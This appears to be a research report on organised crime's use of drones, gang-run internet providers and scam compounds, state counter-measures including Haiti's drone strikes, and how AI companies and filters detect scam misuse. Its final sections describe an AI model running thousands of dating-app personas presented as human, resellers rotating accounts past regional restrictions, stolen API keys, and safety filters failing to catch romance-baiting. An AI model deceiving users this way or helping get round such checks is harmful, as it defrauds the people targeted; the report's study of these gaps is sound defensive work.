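### Catatumbo: what displaced 54,000 people?

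Greater Belize Media's *Drones Are Becoming Organized Crime's Weapon of Choice Across Latin America* cites an unnamed 2025 report for the finding that drone attacks "contributed to displacing" more than 54,000 people in Catatumbo, a coca-growing region on Colombia's border with Venezuela. The number is credible as a count of people who fled the war there, but not as a measure of the drones' effect.

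Guerrilla groups had regulated life in Catatumbo since the 1970s. By 2019, the ELN, the 33rd Front (a faction of former FARC guerrillas) and two other groups had divided up the coca fields, laboratories, smuggling routes and extortion income. The agreement held while coca prices were low and broke down as the market recovered. On 16 January 2025, the ELN attacked the 33rd Front to take the whole region.

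*De humanitaire situatie in Catatumbo* (2026), a report by Belgium's asylum authority, CGVS, describes how the ELN's offensive began. ELN fighters went from house to house with lists of names, looking for supporters of the 33rd Front, community leaders and former guerrillas who had signed the 2016 peace agreement. They dragged people outside and shot them in front of their families. More than 36,000 people fled within days.

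A Global Initiative article written in early 2025, while the crisis was still growing, gives the same total of over 54,000 displaced. It attributes the displacement to fighting between the ELN and the FARC dissidents and doesn't mention drones. The UN refugee agency also attributed the mass displacement of more than 57,000 people between January and March to clashes between the two groups, according to *Catatumbo, Norte de Santander*, part of a report by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). Someone may have attributed the total for the whole war to drones because they were the newest part of it.

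The wording "contributed to" makes the claim hard to disprove, since it would be true even if drones had frightened only a few families into leaving. It would be more accurate to write that over 54,000 people fled fighting in which armed groups also used drones.

Displacement continued after the first months. Colombia's official victims' register recorded 101,587 people forced from their homes in Catatumbo in 2025, equivalent to 27% of the region's 377,000 people, although some may have fled, returned and fled again. The register doesn't break down the total by the type of weapon that forced people to leave.

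In one recent case, drones were clearly the means of expulsion. In March 2026, members of the 33rd Front flew drones with loudspeakers over the village of Filogringo and told residents to evacuate. CGVS reports that 161 families left as a direct result. At four people per family, that would be about 640 people, just over 1% of 54,000.

Even there, the drone was only part of the threat. Less than three months earlier, the 33rd Front had attacked Filogringo during a raid on two villages. Houses were set on fire and more than 50 families fled, so residents knew what could happen if they ignored the message. A loudspeaker on a truck might have had the same effect, but someone would have had to drive it through territory that the ELN contested.

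### Catatumbo: fear of going outside

The better-documented effect of drones in Catatumbo is that people stay at home. Residents fear an attack from the air, so armed men don't have to stand guard to keep them inside. CGVS cites researchers who call this "functional confinement". Drones have hovered over schools during lessons, and parents have withdrawn their children. Some village schools closed for a time.

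Confinement of this kind would give an armed group some control over people's movements without having to guard them. It is also indiscriminate. Residents can't tell whether a drone is looking for them, for a rival's fighters or for nothing in particular, so those who obey every order may still be afraid to go out. A group that wants people to follow specific rules needs other ways to distinguish those who obey from those who don't.

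The armed groups in Catatumbo still control residents mostly by hand. Men in camouflage stop vehicles at roadblocks, search luggage and look through phones and computers for suspicious content. The groups also collect extortion fees and set rules of conduct. In a growing number of villages, residents no longer speak to outsiders. At least 51 community leaders have been threatened, silenced or driven out. Colombia's human rights ombudsman found that the groups also use checkpoints to pick out vulnerable children for recruitment.

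Drones have not replaced gunmen. The ELN front responsible for the region has more than 2,000 fighters, while the 33rd Front has about 500. The ELN took about 90% of its rival's territory early on, more likely because of its larger force than because of drones. The 33rd Front then used drones too, in its counteroffensive from December 2025.

Counts of drone activity make drones look more decisive than this. Colombia's defence minister reported 48,156 drone flights over the region and 1,692 foiled attacks by November 2025, and said 30 drones had reached their targets. These are grade 3 figures from a ministry that wanted credit for its defences. Researchers at the Colombian foundation PARES counted 121 people killed or injured by drones in 2025, half of them civilians. No published account of these attacks establishes that AI chose or followed a target.

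### Rio de Janeiro and Ceará: taking over the internet

Brazilian gangs have gone further than Mexican or Colombian groups in making money from technology that residents themselves use. In Rio, Comando Vermelho, its rival Terceiro Comando Puro and the militias already controlled neighbourhoods before they moved into broadband. Slattery (2022), in *In Brazil, your internet provider may be a mobster, cops say*, pieced together the usual method from interviews with more than 20 technicians, industry representatives and police officials:

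1. Thieves steal or destroy a legitimate provider's equipment.
2. When a repair crew arrives, armed men tell it not to come back.
3. A company linked to the gang or militia offers a replacement service, often using the old provider's cables and stolen equipment.
4. Residents sign up or go without.

Some of the new companies belong to gang members, and others to businesspeople who pay the gang to keep competitors away. Corrupt employees of large providers sell them equipment and expertise. By 2021, Oi, one of Brazil's largest providers, listed 105 places in Rio where its crews couldn't safely work, four times as many as in 2019. The pandemic had made the business more attractive, because families needed an internet connection for school and work.

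Some customers told Slattery that their service providers were slow to fix faults and impatient about late bills. In the Campo Grande district, a man came to one resident's door each month to collect 35 reais ($6.80) in cash.

By October 2026, the scheme had become one of Comando Vermelho's main sources of income in some areas. Grandi (2026), in *PF prende 19 e bloqueia R$ 558 milhões do Comando Vermelho*, reports on a federal police operation against internet providers in Alemão, Penha and Chapadão, three large groups of favelas. Authorised providers paid the gang a monthly "tariff" to operate. According to the police, the gang's accounts show that internet charges made up more than 40% of its takings in Penha in one month. Police arrested 19 people, including a city councillor, and froze 558 million reais.

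The 40% figure so far rests on a police description of the gang's ledgers, which could themselves become grade 1 evidence in court. It covers one month in one area, and the police may have chosen a striking month. Still, a broader official estimate is consistent with it. Small Wars Journal's *The Comando Vermelho's Mobile App* (2025) cites Rio's public security department as saying that only 11% of the gang's profits come from drugs, with most of the rest from extorting shops and controlling services.

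If that is even roughly right, Comando Vermelho now earns money much as the militias do, and Lessing's 2020 description of Rio's drug gangs as groups that typically collect no taxes no longer fits it. Its reason to govern would then shift from keeping streets quiet for drug sales to mainly keeping residents from using any other provider.

Its rivals do the same. Gomes (2026), in *Polícia Civil mira esquema clandestino de internet na Ilha do Governador*, reports that Terceiro Comando Puro imposed a monopoly on internet service in another part of the city. Band's *Facção obriga moradores a usar internet clonada no Rio de Janeiro* (2026) reports that criminals invaded a housing complex and forced residents to use the gang's internet and telephone services.

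The takeover was more disruptive in the north-eastern state of Ceará. *Brazil’s Gangs Expand Their Control Over Internet Services* (Cavalari, 2025) reports at least 13 attacks on legal providers over six weeks in February and March 2025. About 90% of internet users in the town of Caridade were offline for weeks. Tribuna de Minas attributes the violence to members of Comando Vermelho, who demanded a fee from the companies.

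The attacks could serve two purposes. Cavalari suggests that gangs want to push out legitimate companies and sell the service themselves, but a demand for a fee suggests that they would also accept a share of someone else's business. Gangs may pursue both. The Igarapé Institute (2026), a Brazilian think tank, describes how large criminal groups increasingly leave extortion and local management to semi-independent operators, so one local boss might want to run a network while another prefers to charge a company that runs one.

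### The motorcycle-taxi app

In August 2025, police in Rio raided a ride-hailing operation in Vila Kennedy. They said the Comando Vermelho gang had developed an app and forced motorcycle-taxi drivers to install it. According to Newsday, more than 300 drivers were registered, and the app made up to a million reais (about $185,000) a month. One team threatened the drivers, and another collected the money and passed it to the local drug boss. Brazilian media had also reported that the gang banned Uber and its competitor 99 in some areas.

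The police called the million reais a month profit, but it may have been the total value of the fares, or the figure for the best month rather than a typical one. Divided among 300 drivers, it is about 3,300 reais each, more than twice Brazil's monthly minimum wage in 2025. Drivers could hardly have handed over that much and still earned a living, unless many more than 300 were working.

The app, Rotax Mobli, was advertised as "the only app that gets through the barricade". Small Wars Journal explains that gangs block streets with concrete, burnt-out cars and rubble to slow the police and control who comes in. The barricades also keep out ordinary taxis, so Comando Vermelho was selling a way past an obstacle it had created. Residents might well have found the app useful, even though it made the gang harder to avoid.

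### What control of a network or app gives a gang

A gang can make money from an internet network by owning the provider or by taxing it. If 3,000 homes in a neighbourhood each pay 35 reais a month, for example, the network brings in 105,000 reais. A gang that owns the provider keeps what is left after paying for technicians, equipment and a connection to the wider internet. If it instead charges an independent provider a third of revenue, it gets 35,000 reais and needs no technical staff. The second arrangement resembles the taxes on coltan in eastern Congo. A network is easy to tax because its cables and distribution boxes are hard to hide and one company can pay on behalf of thousands of customers.

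A subscription also makes punishment easier. In the earlier model of an extortion fee, a gang often knew who had refused to pay but couldn't punish them all. An internet provider's billing system can identify an unpaid account, and a technician can disconnect it without hurting anyone. The threat of disconnection works only if residents can't buy a connection elsewhere, so the gang still needs violence. But it can direct most of that violence at competing companies rather than customers.

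Broadband cables make control of particular streets more valuable to gangs because the cables have to run through those streets to reach a house, whereas mobile phones may have made American street corners less valuable. Brazil's federal police say that the internet trade is fuelling the gangs' wars over territory, which fits this explanation. Mobile data could weaken a gang's monopoly on internet service by giving residents another connection, unless the gang also controls or sabotages the phone masts.

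The second benefit is data. A home internet provider normally knows a customer's name, address and payment history. It can see when the connection is in use and often which websites or services it reaches. Encryption usually hides the content, so a gang that runs the network might learn that someone used WhatsApp but not what they wrote. A ride-hailing app can record where and when each trip starts and ends, and a gang looking for informants would value a list of trips to the police station.

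There appears to be no public evidence that Comando Vermelho used either kind of data this way. The police accounts concern money and coercion, and the gang might not have kept the records or had anyone who could search them. Looking up one person's trips also wouldn't require AI.

A gang's power to decide which companies enter, which drivers work and which homes stay connected may matter more than the data. The gang could use that power against a resident who breaks an unrelated rule, such as by talking to the police, though there is no documented case of this. Control over access also complicates enforcement. Before closing the providers in Operation Backbone, the authorities had to plan how to keep residents online, because a sudden shutdown would have harmed the people the gang was exploiting.

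Running an internet provider makes a gang easier to find. The provider needs customers, cables and a supplier of bandwidth, and often a licence and bank accounts. Police can freeze the accounts, and the telecommunications regulator can withdraw the licence. Collecting extortion fees in cash gives the authorities much less to trace or shut down.

### Myanmar and Cambodia: renting out a protected place

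Scam compounds also depend on control of a place, but many of their owners act as landlords and need not run any fraud themselves. They rent offices and dormitories to fraud companies, supply electricity, internet connections and guards, and arrange protection by officials or armed groups. That protection may be worth more than the buildings. The fraud companies bring the managers, the scripts and usually the workers. The arrangement lets a company set up quickly in a country where it has no armed force or political allies of its own.

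An ethnic Karen militia controlled much of the land around Myawaddy, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, before online fraud arrived. The militia, formerly a border guard force under Myanmar's army, now calls itself the Karen National Army. Developers built casinos there, and parts of the business turned to online fraud when the pandemic kept gamblers away. In May 2025 the US Treasury accused the militia of leasing land to criminal groups, selling them utilities and guarding their compounds. The accusation is a grade 3 claim, but it fits the landlord role exactly.

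Scam compounds in Cambodia relied more often on politically connected business owners than on militias. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged the chairman of Prince Group, one of the country's largest conglomerates, with directing forced-labour scam compounds and bribing officials to protect them. The company denied wrongdoing. Prosecutors said the chairman's records described two sites with 1,250 phones controlling 76,000 social media accounts. Ordinary automation can run many accounts from racks of phones, so this doesn't establish that the sites used AI.

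These landlords and their tenants mainly rule a captive workforce rather than a neighbourhood. Guards watch the gates, and managers may take workers' passports or impose debts to stop them leaving. Villagers outside the fence may also earn money from the compound or fear its guards.

Governments put far more pressure on the compounds in 2025. In February, Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet connections to several border areas of Myanmar. The compounds switched to generators and satellite terminals, but the militia released more than 7,000 people over the following weeks. In October, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, a large compound near Myawaddy, and said it had found more than 2,000 people there. More than 1,500 people fled to Thailand.

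In January 2026 Cambodia arrested the Prince Group chairman and sent him to China. Thousands of people then left compounds around the country, some apparently released by managers who expected raids. Many were foreigners with no passport or money, and they gathered outside their embassies to ask for help.

These operations damaged particular compounds, but the industry had survived similar losses. In late 2023, an alliance of armed groups fighting Myanmar's army attacked Laukkaing, a scam centre on the Chinese border, and the families who had run its compounds lost power. But fraud companies kept operating on the Thai border and in Cambodia. In April 2025, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime warned that syndicates were moving into more remote parts of Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia, and expanding into Africa, South Asia, the Pacific and Latin America.

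In March 2026, INTERPOL still described scam centres as growing in number and scale, which suggests that the crackdowns moved at least part of the industry rather than closing it. The evidence is less clear about who moved where. The scam centres that African authorities report in their countries, for example, may be run by new local groups rather than by companies that left Myawaddy.

The landlord arrangement helps explain why companies can move. They can take their computers, scripts and experienced managers with them, and their workers too if someone pays for transport, but they have to find another protected place with a good internet connection. A landlord who loses official protection has a much bigger problem, because land can't be moved.

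### Access to AI, or to what AI needs

Among the places in the table, only the scam zones have good evidence of everyday AI use, which comes from Gressel and colleagues' interviews with workers. The workers' companies told them which models to avoid, and this is the closest any of these groups came to governing access to AI. The companies were controlling staff at work, as an ordinary employer does, except that their managers could enforce the rules with violence.

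The companies depended on OpenAI, an American company that ran ChatGPT on its own computers and could close their accounts. A compound that ran an open-weight model on site would avoid that risk, and its owner could rent out access to the model along with the desks. There is no publicly confirmed case of a compound owner doing this.

In Brazil, a gang with an internet monopoly could in principle block a chatbot or a bank's website, but it has little reason to, because blocking popular services would make the connection it sells less valuable. It also could not easily charge extra for AI, because several companies offer free chatbots that anyone with mobile data can reach. A monopoly on cooking gas is much easier to enforce, because the bottles have to pass the gang's barricades.

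The available evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that criminal groups govern networks and workplaces on which AI use depends, but not access to AI itself. Their gunmen can reach cables, antennas and compounds, but not a model running on a distant company's computers.

This could change if a gang began using a model to analyse the information its network or app collected, for instance to identify possible informants. Residents would then be subject to AI without any say in its use, even though their own access to chatbots stayed the same. That is still a grade 4 possibility. Investigators could help to test it by checking computers seized from providers in Rio for searches of customer records, as well as for payments.

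## What happens when states use the same technology against criminal groups?

Governments can buy the same drones and cameras as criminal groups, and can also deploy radar, lasers and soldiers. Mexico, Colombia, Brazil and the United States have responded to criminal drones mostly with defences and surveillance, while Haiti's government used explosive drones to kill suspected gang members.

### How to stop a drone

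A defender first has to notice the drone. Radio receivers pick up signals between the drone and its pilot. Radar detects echoes from the aircraft, though a small drone can look much like a bird. Microphones can detect the sound of the motors at short range, and a person can use ordinary or infrared cameras to confirm a detection. Each type of sensor misses some drones, so Ginn and Goodwin recommend combining several. They report that detection systems increasingly use AI to classify the sensor data.

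The simplest way to stop a drone is to jam it by flooding its radio frequencies with noise, so the pilot loses control or the video feed. Some jammers also block satellite navigation, and other systems can take control of the drone. A net can tangle its propellers, but net guns have a short range. Otherwise the defender has to destroy the drone with gunfire, a missile, another drone or a laser, or disable its electronics with a microwave weapon.

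Capturing a drone is often more useful than destroying it. Its memory may show where it took off, and its serial numbers can lead investigators to a seller. Researchers found that DJI drones broadcast their own location and the pilot's without encryption. Ginn and Goodwin point out that fixing this privacy flaw would take away one way for police to find pilots.

A fibre-optic drone has no radio link, so defenders can't jam it or detect it by its radio signals. They can still find it with radar, microphones or cameras, and stop it with nets or gunfire. A drone flying a preset route may also emit no radio signals, but blocking its satellite navigation could send it off course.

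Defence can cost far more than attack. Small Wars Journal's *Drones and Border Cartels* (2026) puts the price of an FPV drone attributed to the Jalisco cartel at about $600. In January 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a $115 million plan to buy counter-drone technology, enough to buy about 190,000 of those drones. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because sensors and jammers are reusable and the plan also covered events such as the World Cup. A more basic problem is that an attacker needs only one unprotected place. If a state spent $50,000 protecting each of 200 police stations, it would pay $10 million before hiring anyone to run the equipment, and a gang could still send five drones to an undefended town hall for $3,000.

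### Deployments in 2026

By September 2026, Mexico had deployed 165 counter-drone systems along its northern border, according to Greater Belize Media. That is an average of one every 19 kilometres, though the army presumably concentrates them around cities and crossings. They may help against smuggling and against attacks like the one in October 2025, when three explosive drones hit the state attorney general's building in Tijuana. But they can't protect villages in Michoacán, hundreds of kilometres to the south. Police there have some equipment of their own. Photographs in Associated Press' *How Mexican cartels employ drones as tools to smuggle drugs* (2026) show them presenting a signal jammer to reporters in March 2025. Mexico and the United States have since agreed to cooperate more closely on counter-drone technology, according to *Cheap Drones Are A Costly Problem For Governments in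 Latin America* (Horrell, 2026).

Brazil created a drone unit within its police intelligence operations, and Colombia arranged to borrow American surveillance drones to watch trafficking corridors, but neither measure directly stops an armed drone in flight.

Colombia has published the closest thing to a measurement of how well anti-drone defences work. The defence minister's figures for Catatumbo imply that they stopped 98% of drone attacks there. But a "foiled attack" could be any drone that turned back near a jammer, including one that was only filming. Nationally, the ministry's count of effective attacks on the security forces rose more than fivefold in 2025, though the defences may have prevented a larger increase.

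American detection figures are no easier to interpret. Homeland Security tracked more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the Mexican border in the last six months of 2024, a rate of about 54,000 a year. A border official told a Small Wars Journal reporter of 34,682 flights in the 12 months to September 2025. Smugglers may have flown less, or the agency may have counted differently. Not every drone near a border belongs to a cartel, as sensors also detected 7,678 flights along the Canadian border.

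### The El Paso closure

In February 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, Texas. Federal officials blamed an incursion by Mexican cartel drones. It soon became clear that the FAA was more worried about the danger to commercial flights from a new laser being tested as a weapon against such drones. The agency lifted the restrictions on 11 February, after less than eight hours.

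Both accounts could be partly true. Sensors along the border were detecting about 95 drone flights a day, so there may well have been one nearby. But drones had been crossing for years without officials closing the city's airport, so their presence doesn't explain the order. The officials' first statement was a grade 3 claim, and anyone who counted the closure as a cartel attack on American aviation would have been wrong.

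Around the start of September, US forces used a laser system to shoot down three drones linked to Mexican cartels near the Texas border. Greater Belize Media describes this as the system's first such use. It is some evidence that the laser works, but it doesn't show whether forces can use it safely beside a busy airport. Debris could also fall on the Mexican side. Henry Ziemer, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Small Wars Journal that a miscalculation could cause an international incident.

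### New police powers and existing crimes

Recent American laws mainly change who may stop a drone. Until December 2025, only federal officers could legally disable or destroy one. The SAFER SKIES Act extended that power to trained state and local police protecting public gatherings, critical infrastructure and prisons. A security industry lobbyist welcomed the law but expected police at major events such as the World Cup to be trained before forces along the border. Arizona had already given officers immunity from lawsuits for shooting down a drone within 15 miles of the border if they suspect it is being used for smuggling or other illegal activity.

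The European Union has no single offence of criminal drone use. Ginn and Goodwin explain that EU drone rules cover matters such as registration, remote identification and pilots' skills, and that breaking them can lead to administrative penalties. Prosecutors otherwise rely on national laws against smuggling, endangering aircraft, unlawful surveillance or weapons offences. In practice, only authorised state services such as the police and the military may jam or bring down a drone.

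A specific offence probably wouldn't deter a group willing to bomb a police station. It could still help if it covered preparation, such as fitting a bomb release to a drone, because police could then arrest someone before the drone takes off.

### Haiti's explosive drones

In March 2025, a task force created by Haiti's prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, began attacking gangs with small commercial-style drones carrying explosives. By the middle of that year, gangs controlled about 90% of the capital, Port-au-Prince, according to the United Nations. Haitian police officers run the task force with Vectus Global, a private military company led by Erik Prince, who founded the defunct security firm Blackwater. Swissinfo reports that Vectus supplied around 100 foreign contractors. The US State Department licensed the company's work. Operators steer the drones remotely by live video rather than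 with AI.

Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, according to extracts in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). The dead included 43 adults who were reportedly not gang members and 17 children. This brings the civilian total to 60, or about 5% of the deaths, although some accounts mention only the 43 adults as civilians. Another 738 people were injured, at least 49 of whom were reportedly not gang members.

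The UN human rights office also counted 60 unaffiliated people killed and 49 injured, but its figures include helicopter attacks and divide the dead into 47 adults and 13 children. The matching totals suggest the two organisations used much of the same data, so one doesn't independently confirm the other.

This is grade 2 evidence of how many people died, but weaker evidence of who they were. No court tried the other 1,183 people, and a man beside a gang leader may be a bodyguard, a relative or a neighbour. The UN has said that up to half of Haiti's gang members are children, according to ABC News' *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate* (2026). So the people counted as gang members may include boys the gangs had recruited by force.

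Recorded harm to residents later fell. BINUH, the UN office in Haiti, attributed 69 casualties among the general population to drones in the first quarter of 2026. (Small Wars Journal's analysis describes these as deaths in a single strike, but the UN statement it quotes gives a total for the quarter.) BINUH counted nine in the second quarter. In the third, drones killed four people and injured ten, apparently bystanders, according to Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026). The task force may have become more careful or carried out fewer strikes in crowded areas. Documented cases of executions or attempted executions by police rose from 14 in the second quarter to 44 in the third.

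### The case for the strikes and the case against

The government's strongest argument is that ordinary policing had failed. Officers couldn't enter many gang strongholds, and residents were living with massacres, kidnapping and rape. Drones let the state reach gang leaders without sending police down streets the gangs controlled. ABC News' *Haitians dare to dream of new life as forces sharpen attacks* (2026) reports that Fils-Aimé defended the later deployment of Salvadoran troops by saying that Haitians had a right to "a life free from fear, terror and gang domination".

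The strikes also forced leaders to keep moving and made it harder for gangs to attack in daylight, according to a passage from GI-TOC's *Brokers and Patrons* (2026) reproduced by Small Wars Journal.

The main legal objection concerns when a state may kill. Under human rights law, police may intentionally use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The laws of war allow an army to target enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, but they apply only if the violence is intense enough and the gangs organised enough for the fighting to count as an armed conflict. Even then, attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm.

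Human Rights Watch considers the drone strikes in Haiti apparently unlawful and at least some of them deliberate extrajudicial killings. Its researchers studied videos of strikes on people who didn't appear to be engaged in violence, according to bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* (2026). The UN human rights office warned that the attacks could amount to targeted killings. Amnesty International's *Haiti* calls on the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework. Without that information, a court would struggle to decide which rules applied or who had broken them.

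Ginn and Goodwin advise against using drones this way even where it might be legal. They argue that strikes have only short-lived effects without courts, prisons and credible police to follow them, and that a gang can present itself as the residents' protector when a strike kills civilians and nobody accepts responsibility. Their main example is an explosion at a birthday gathering in the Cité Soleil district in September 2025. Witnesses and human rights groups said it killed at least 13 people, eight of them children. Officials gave no explanation for at least 48 hours.

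Gangs adapted by digging shelters, fortifying buildings and surrounding their leaders with civilians. Some leaders vowed to buy their own drones, and Haitian prosecutors have investigated 36 people over an alleged attempt to obtain them through the Dominican Republic. Of these, 23 had been released by the spring of 2026. The drones also endanger the forces that own them. Two police officers died when an explosive drone went off by accident at their base, according to a photo caption in Reuters' *60 civilians among hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes* (2026).

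### Did the gangs lose territory?

In March 2026, GI-TOC (2026) wrote that no major gang leader in Haiti had been killed or arrested and that gangs were still expanding their territory and influence. One in four Haitians lived in areas under gang control, according to a UN report covered by Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland (2026). BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) describes security advances in parts of downtown Port-au-Prince early in the year, but also violence spreading beyond the capital. Between July and September, gang members gradually regained a foothold in Bel Air and La Saline, two neighbourhoods that security forces had driven them out of.

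Government forces and their allies gained ground late in the year. El Salvador sent about 2,500 soldiers to Haiti after four of its aviation technicians went missing in an attack in late October. They joined Haitian police and soldiers, vigilantes, Vectus and a UN-backed Gang Suppression Force. In early December, Haitian and Salvadoran forces and Vectus retook a power plant and the coast guard headquarters in Carrefour, on the edge of the capital. Police and Vectus also attacked a stronghold in Grand Ravine that, according to local media, police hadn't entered since 2017. According to a Jamaica Observer headline on 1 December, the prime minister announced that security forces had reclaimed a gang stronghold.

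So gangs did lose territory, but the largest reported losses came after thousands of troops arrived, more than 18 months into the drone campaign. Drones may have made the troops' advances easier. Le Nouvelliste's *Les gangs vont-ils perdre des territoires conquis ?* (2026) cites several sources who said gang leaders feared drones more than the plague, and leaders in hiding can't easily organise a defence. But with so many forces attacking at once, nobody can yet separate the drones' contribution from the soldiers'.

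Holding the ground will be harder. Sophie Rutenbar, a GI-TOC consultant, told the Associated Press before the attack on Carrefour that the local gang leader had "a very strong system of internal governance". The area's police station had been without officers for more than three years. If the state doesn't provide police and a way to settle disputes, the same gang or another could return, as happened in Bel Air.

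State attacks also harm residents through retaliation and fear. During the third quarter, gangs carried out targeted killings in retaliation for security operations and murdered people who refused to pay extortion or obey their rules. Residents told Human Rights Watch that the state's drones made them afraid to leave home, much as people in Catatumbo fear armed groups' drones.

### Police AI where officials are corrupt

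Police might use AI to avoid some of these problems by finding and arresting specific suspects. Face recognition could pick a fugitive out of a crowd, and camera analysis could follow a getaway car across a city. There appears to be no published evidence that either has weakened a criminal group's rule over residents. Arrest counts alone wouldn't show this, since gangs replace their members.

Corruption could cancel the advantage police gain from face recognition. Suppose police locate a wanted gang leader in 20 of every 100 attempts, and five officers know the location before each raid. If each officer has an independent 5% chance of warning the leader, about 77% of the raids stay secret, which gives 15 arrests. Now suppose face recognition doubles the number of leaders located to 40, but 20 people can see each alert. Only 36% of the raids stay secret, and arrests fall to 14. If police limit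 the alert to five people, they make 31 arrests. In this invented example, restricting access increases arrests more than locating twice as many leaders does.

The calculation leaves out the worst danger, that an official could use face recognition to find a witness for the gang. That would be much faster than the hacker in Mexico City could follow one person from camera to camera. A record of every search could expose the official, but only if someone outside the gang's influence checked it. Counter-drone systems have a similar weakness, because smugglers would pay to know where the sensors are or when an operator will switch off a jammer.

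Even honest police with good software might not end gang rule. In Medellín, gangs with drug profits to protect governed more when the state came closer. Cameras that bring patrols more quickly could give gangs the same reason to keep order themselves.

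## What can monitoring detect and stop?

Even if a fraud syndicate can keep its compound out of reach of foreign police, it needs other companies' services to defraud strangers. Suppose a worker in Cambodia texts someone in Ohio, moves the conversation to WhatsApp, translates the replies with ChatGPT and sends the victim a cryptocurrency address. Four kinds of company have each handled part of the crime, and police may later seize the worker's phone.

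| Watcher | What it can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Prompts, answers, account and payment details | Whether a victim paid, and any use of another company's model |
| Messaging platform | Who contacts whom, group names, reports from users | The content of encrypted messages |
| Telecom firm | Phone numbers, SIM cards, bulk texts | Conversations inside apps |
| Payment or cryptocurrency firm | Amounts, accounts and timing | What the scammer told the victim |
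| Police | Files on seized devices, accounts from informants and victims | Groups they haven't yet reached, especially abroad |

A telecom firm might notice one phone using dozens of SIM cards, or a number that texts thousands of strangers and gets few replies. The firm can no longer follow the conversation once the target moves to an app. Police can learn the most from a seized phone, but often only after the victim's money has gone.

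### How AI companies find scam networks

Scammers often exposed their activities by using ChatGPT for office work. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a centre, probably in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to allocate desks and dormitory places and to manage its accounts. Some operators asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a fake dating agency in Cambodia that targeted Indonesian men. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. The agency's staff also had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment.

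A second Cambodian network in the same report posed as law firms that could recover money lost to earlier scams. Its users asked for replies in the style of a lawyer and generated a fake New York bar association card. A request for a fake bar card is much easier to recognise as fraud than a request for a friendly text message.

Other leads came from outside OpenAI. WhatsApp tipped off the company about a network around Poipet, on Cambodia's border with Thailand, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The network's users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned escape attempts. In 2025, another operation happened to send one of its bulk texts to an OpenAI investigator. The operation invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen "investors" chatted about their profits. The scammers had written the whole conversation and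 translated it from Chinese in a single block.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest automated case. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three-quarters of the profiles were personas run by Anthropic's model Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Users bought coins to keep chatting, and the studio hired real people for video calls.

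The model held the conversations itself, which goes well beyond the copying and pasting that scam workers described in 2025. But the studio earned its money from in-app purchases, so nobody had to persuade a victim to hand over their savings. The studio was also a commercial company, and Anthropic doesn't link it to a known crime syndicate.

No single chat revealed the deception. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The accounts were more suspicious because most came through resellers that rotate accounts to get round Anthropic's regional restrictions. The company says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts.

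Account checks work less well when criminals use a real customer's identity, because their traffic can look legitimate to the AI company. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, stole AI access keys from companies they had hacked. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### How much harm did the bans prevent?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said how many accounts it closed in these scam cases. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts banned over a year, but these were banned for malicious cyber activity rather than scams.

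A count of closed accounts wouldn't measure how much harm was prevented, and nobody has published a measurement that does. OpenAI's estimates of the damage come from what scammers typed. In the dating-agency case, their messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. Its currency conversions also need care, since it gives one demand for 20.5 million rupiah as $12,000, when the sum was worth closer to $1,200. These claims about losses are grade 3, even though the companies hold the prompts.

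OpenAI found that large scam centres often restarted after a ban and changed some of their behaviour. When WhatsApp closed one network's investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. Closing an account also does not free workers held in scam compounds.

A better test would follow payments to a network's known cryptocurrency addresses before and after a ban, and compare them with payments to similar networks that kept their accounts. AI companies would need help from payment firms to do this.

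AI may also prevent some fraud directly. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to carry them out. This ratio doesn't measure harm prevented against harm caused, because someone checking a suspicious text may already have decided not to pay, while one scammer's session can produce messages for many victims.

### Why the filters missed romance-baiting

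Gressel and colleagues tested whether safety filters could recognise the trust-building stages of romance-baiting. They couldn't ethically send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 artificial ones. Each covered seven days and stopped before anyone asked for money. Human experts reviewed 40% of them for accuracy.

The researchers ran every message through three tools that developers can use to screen conversations. They counted a conversation as flagged if a tool flagged any message in it. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged five of the 250 conversations, OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 47 and Google's Perspective flagged four. But every flag was for something harmless. For example, OpenAI's tool classified an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Gressel and colleagues therefore put the true detection rate at zero.

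The messages contained no harmful sentences for the filters to detect. "Did you sleep well?" and "What do you do for work?" are ordinary questions from an admirer. They are part of a fraud because the sender's identity is false and a request for money follows weeks later, often from a different person. Llama Guard did much better on fake tax demands, which contain threats and urgent deadlines, and flagged 97.6% of them. The other two tools flagged none of these demands, because their makers designed them mainly to find abusive language.

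A detection rate of zero may slightly understate the usefulness of OpenAI's tool. It flagged 47 romance-baiting conversations but only one of 250 ordinary chats, so even its mistaken flags gave some indication of a scam. However, the ordinary chats may have included little flirting, and a real courtship might trigger the same mistaken flags.

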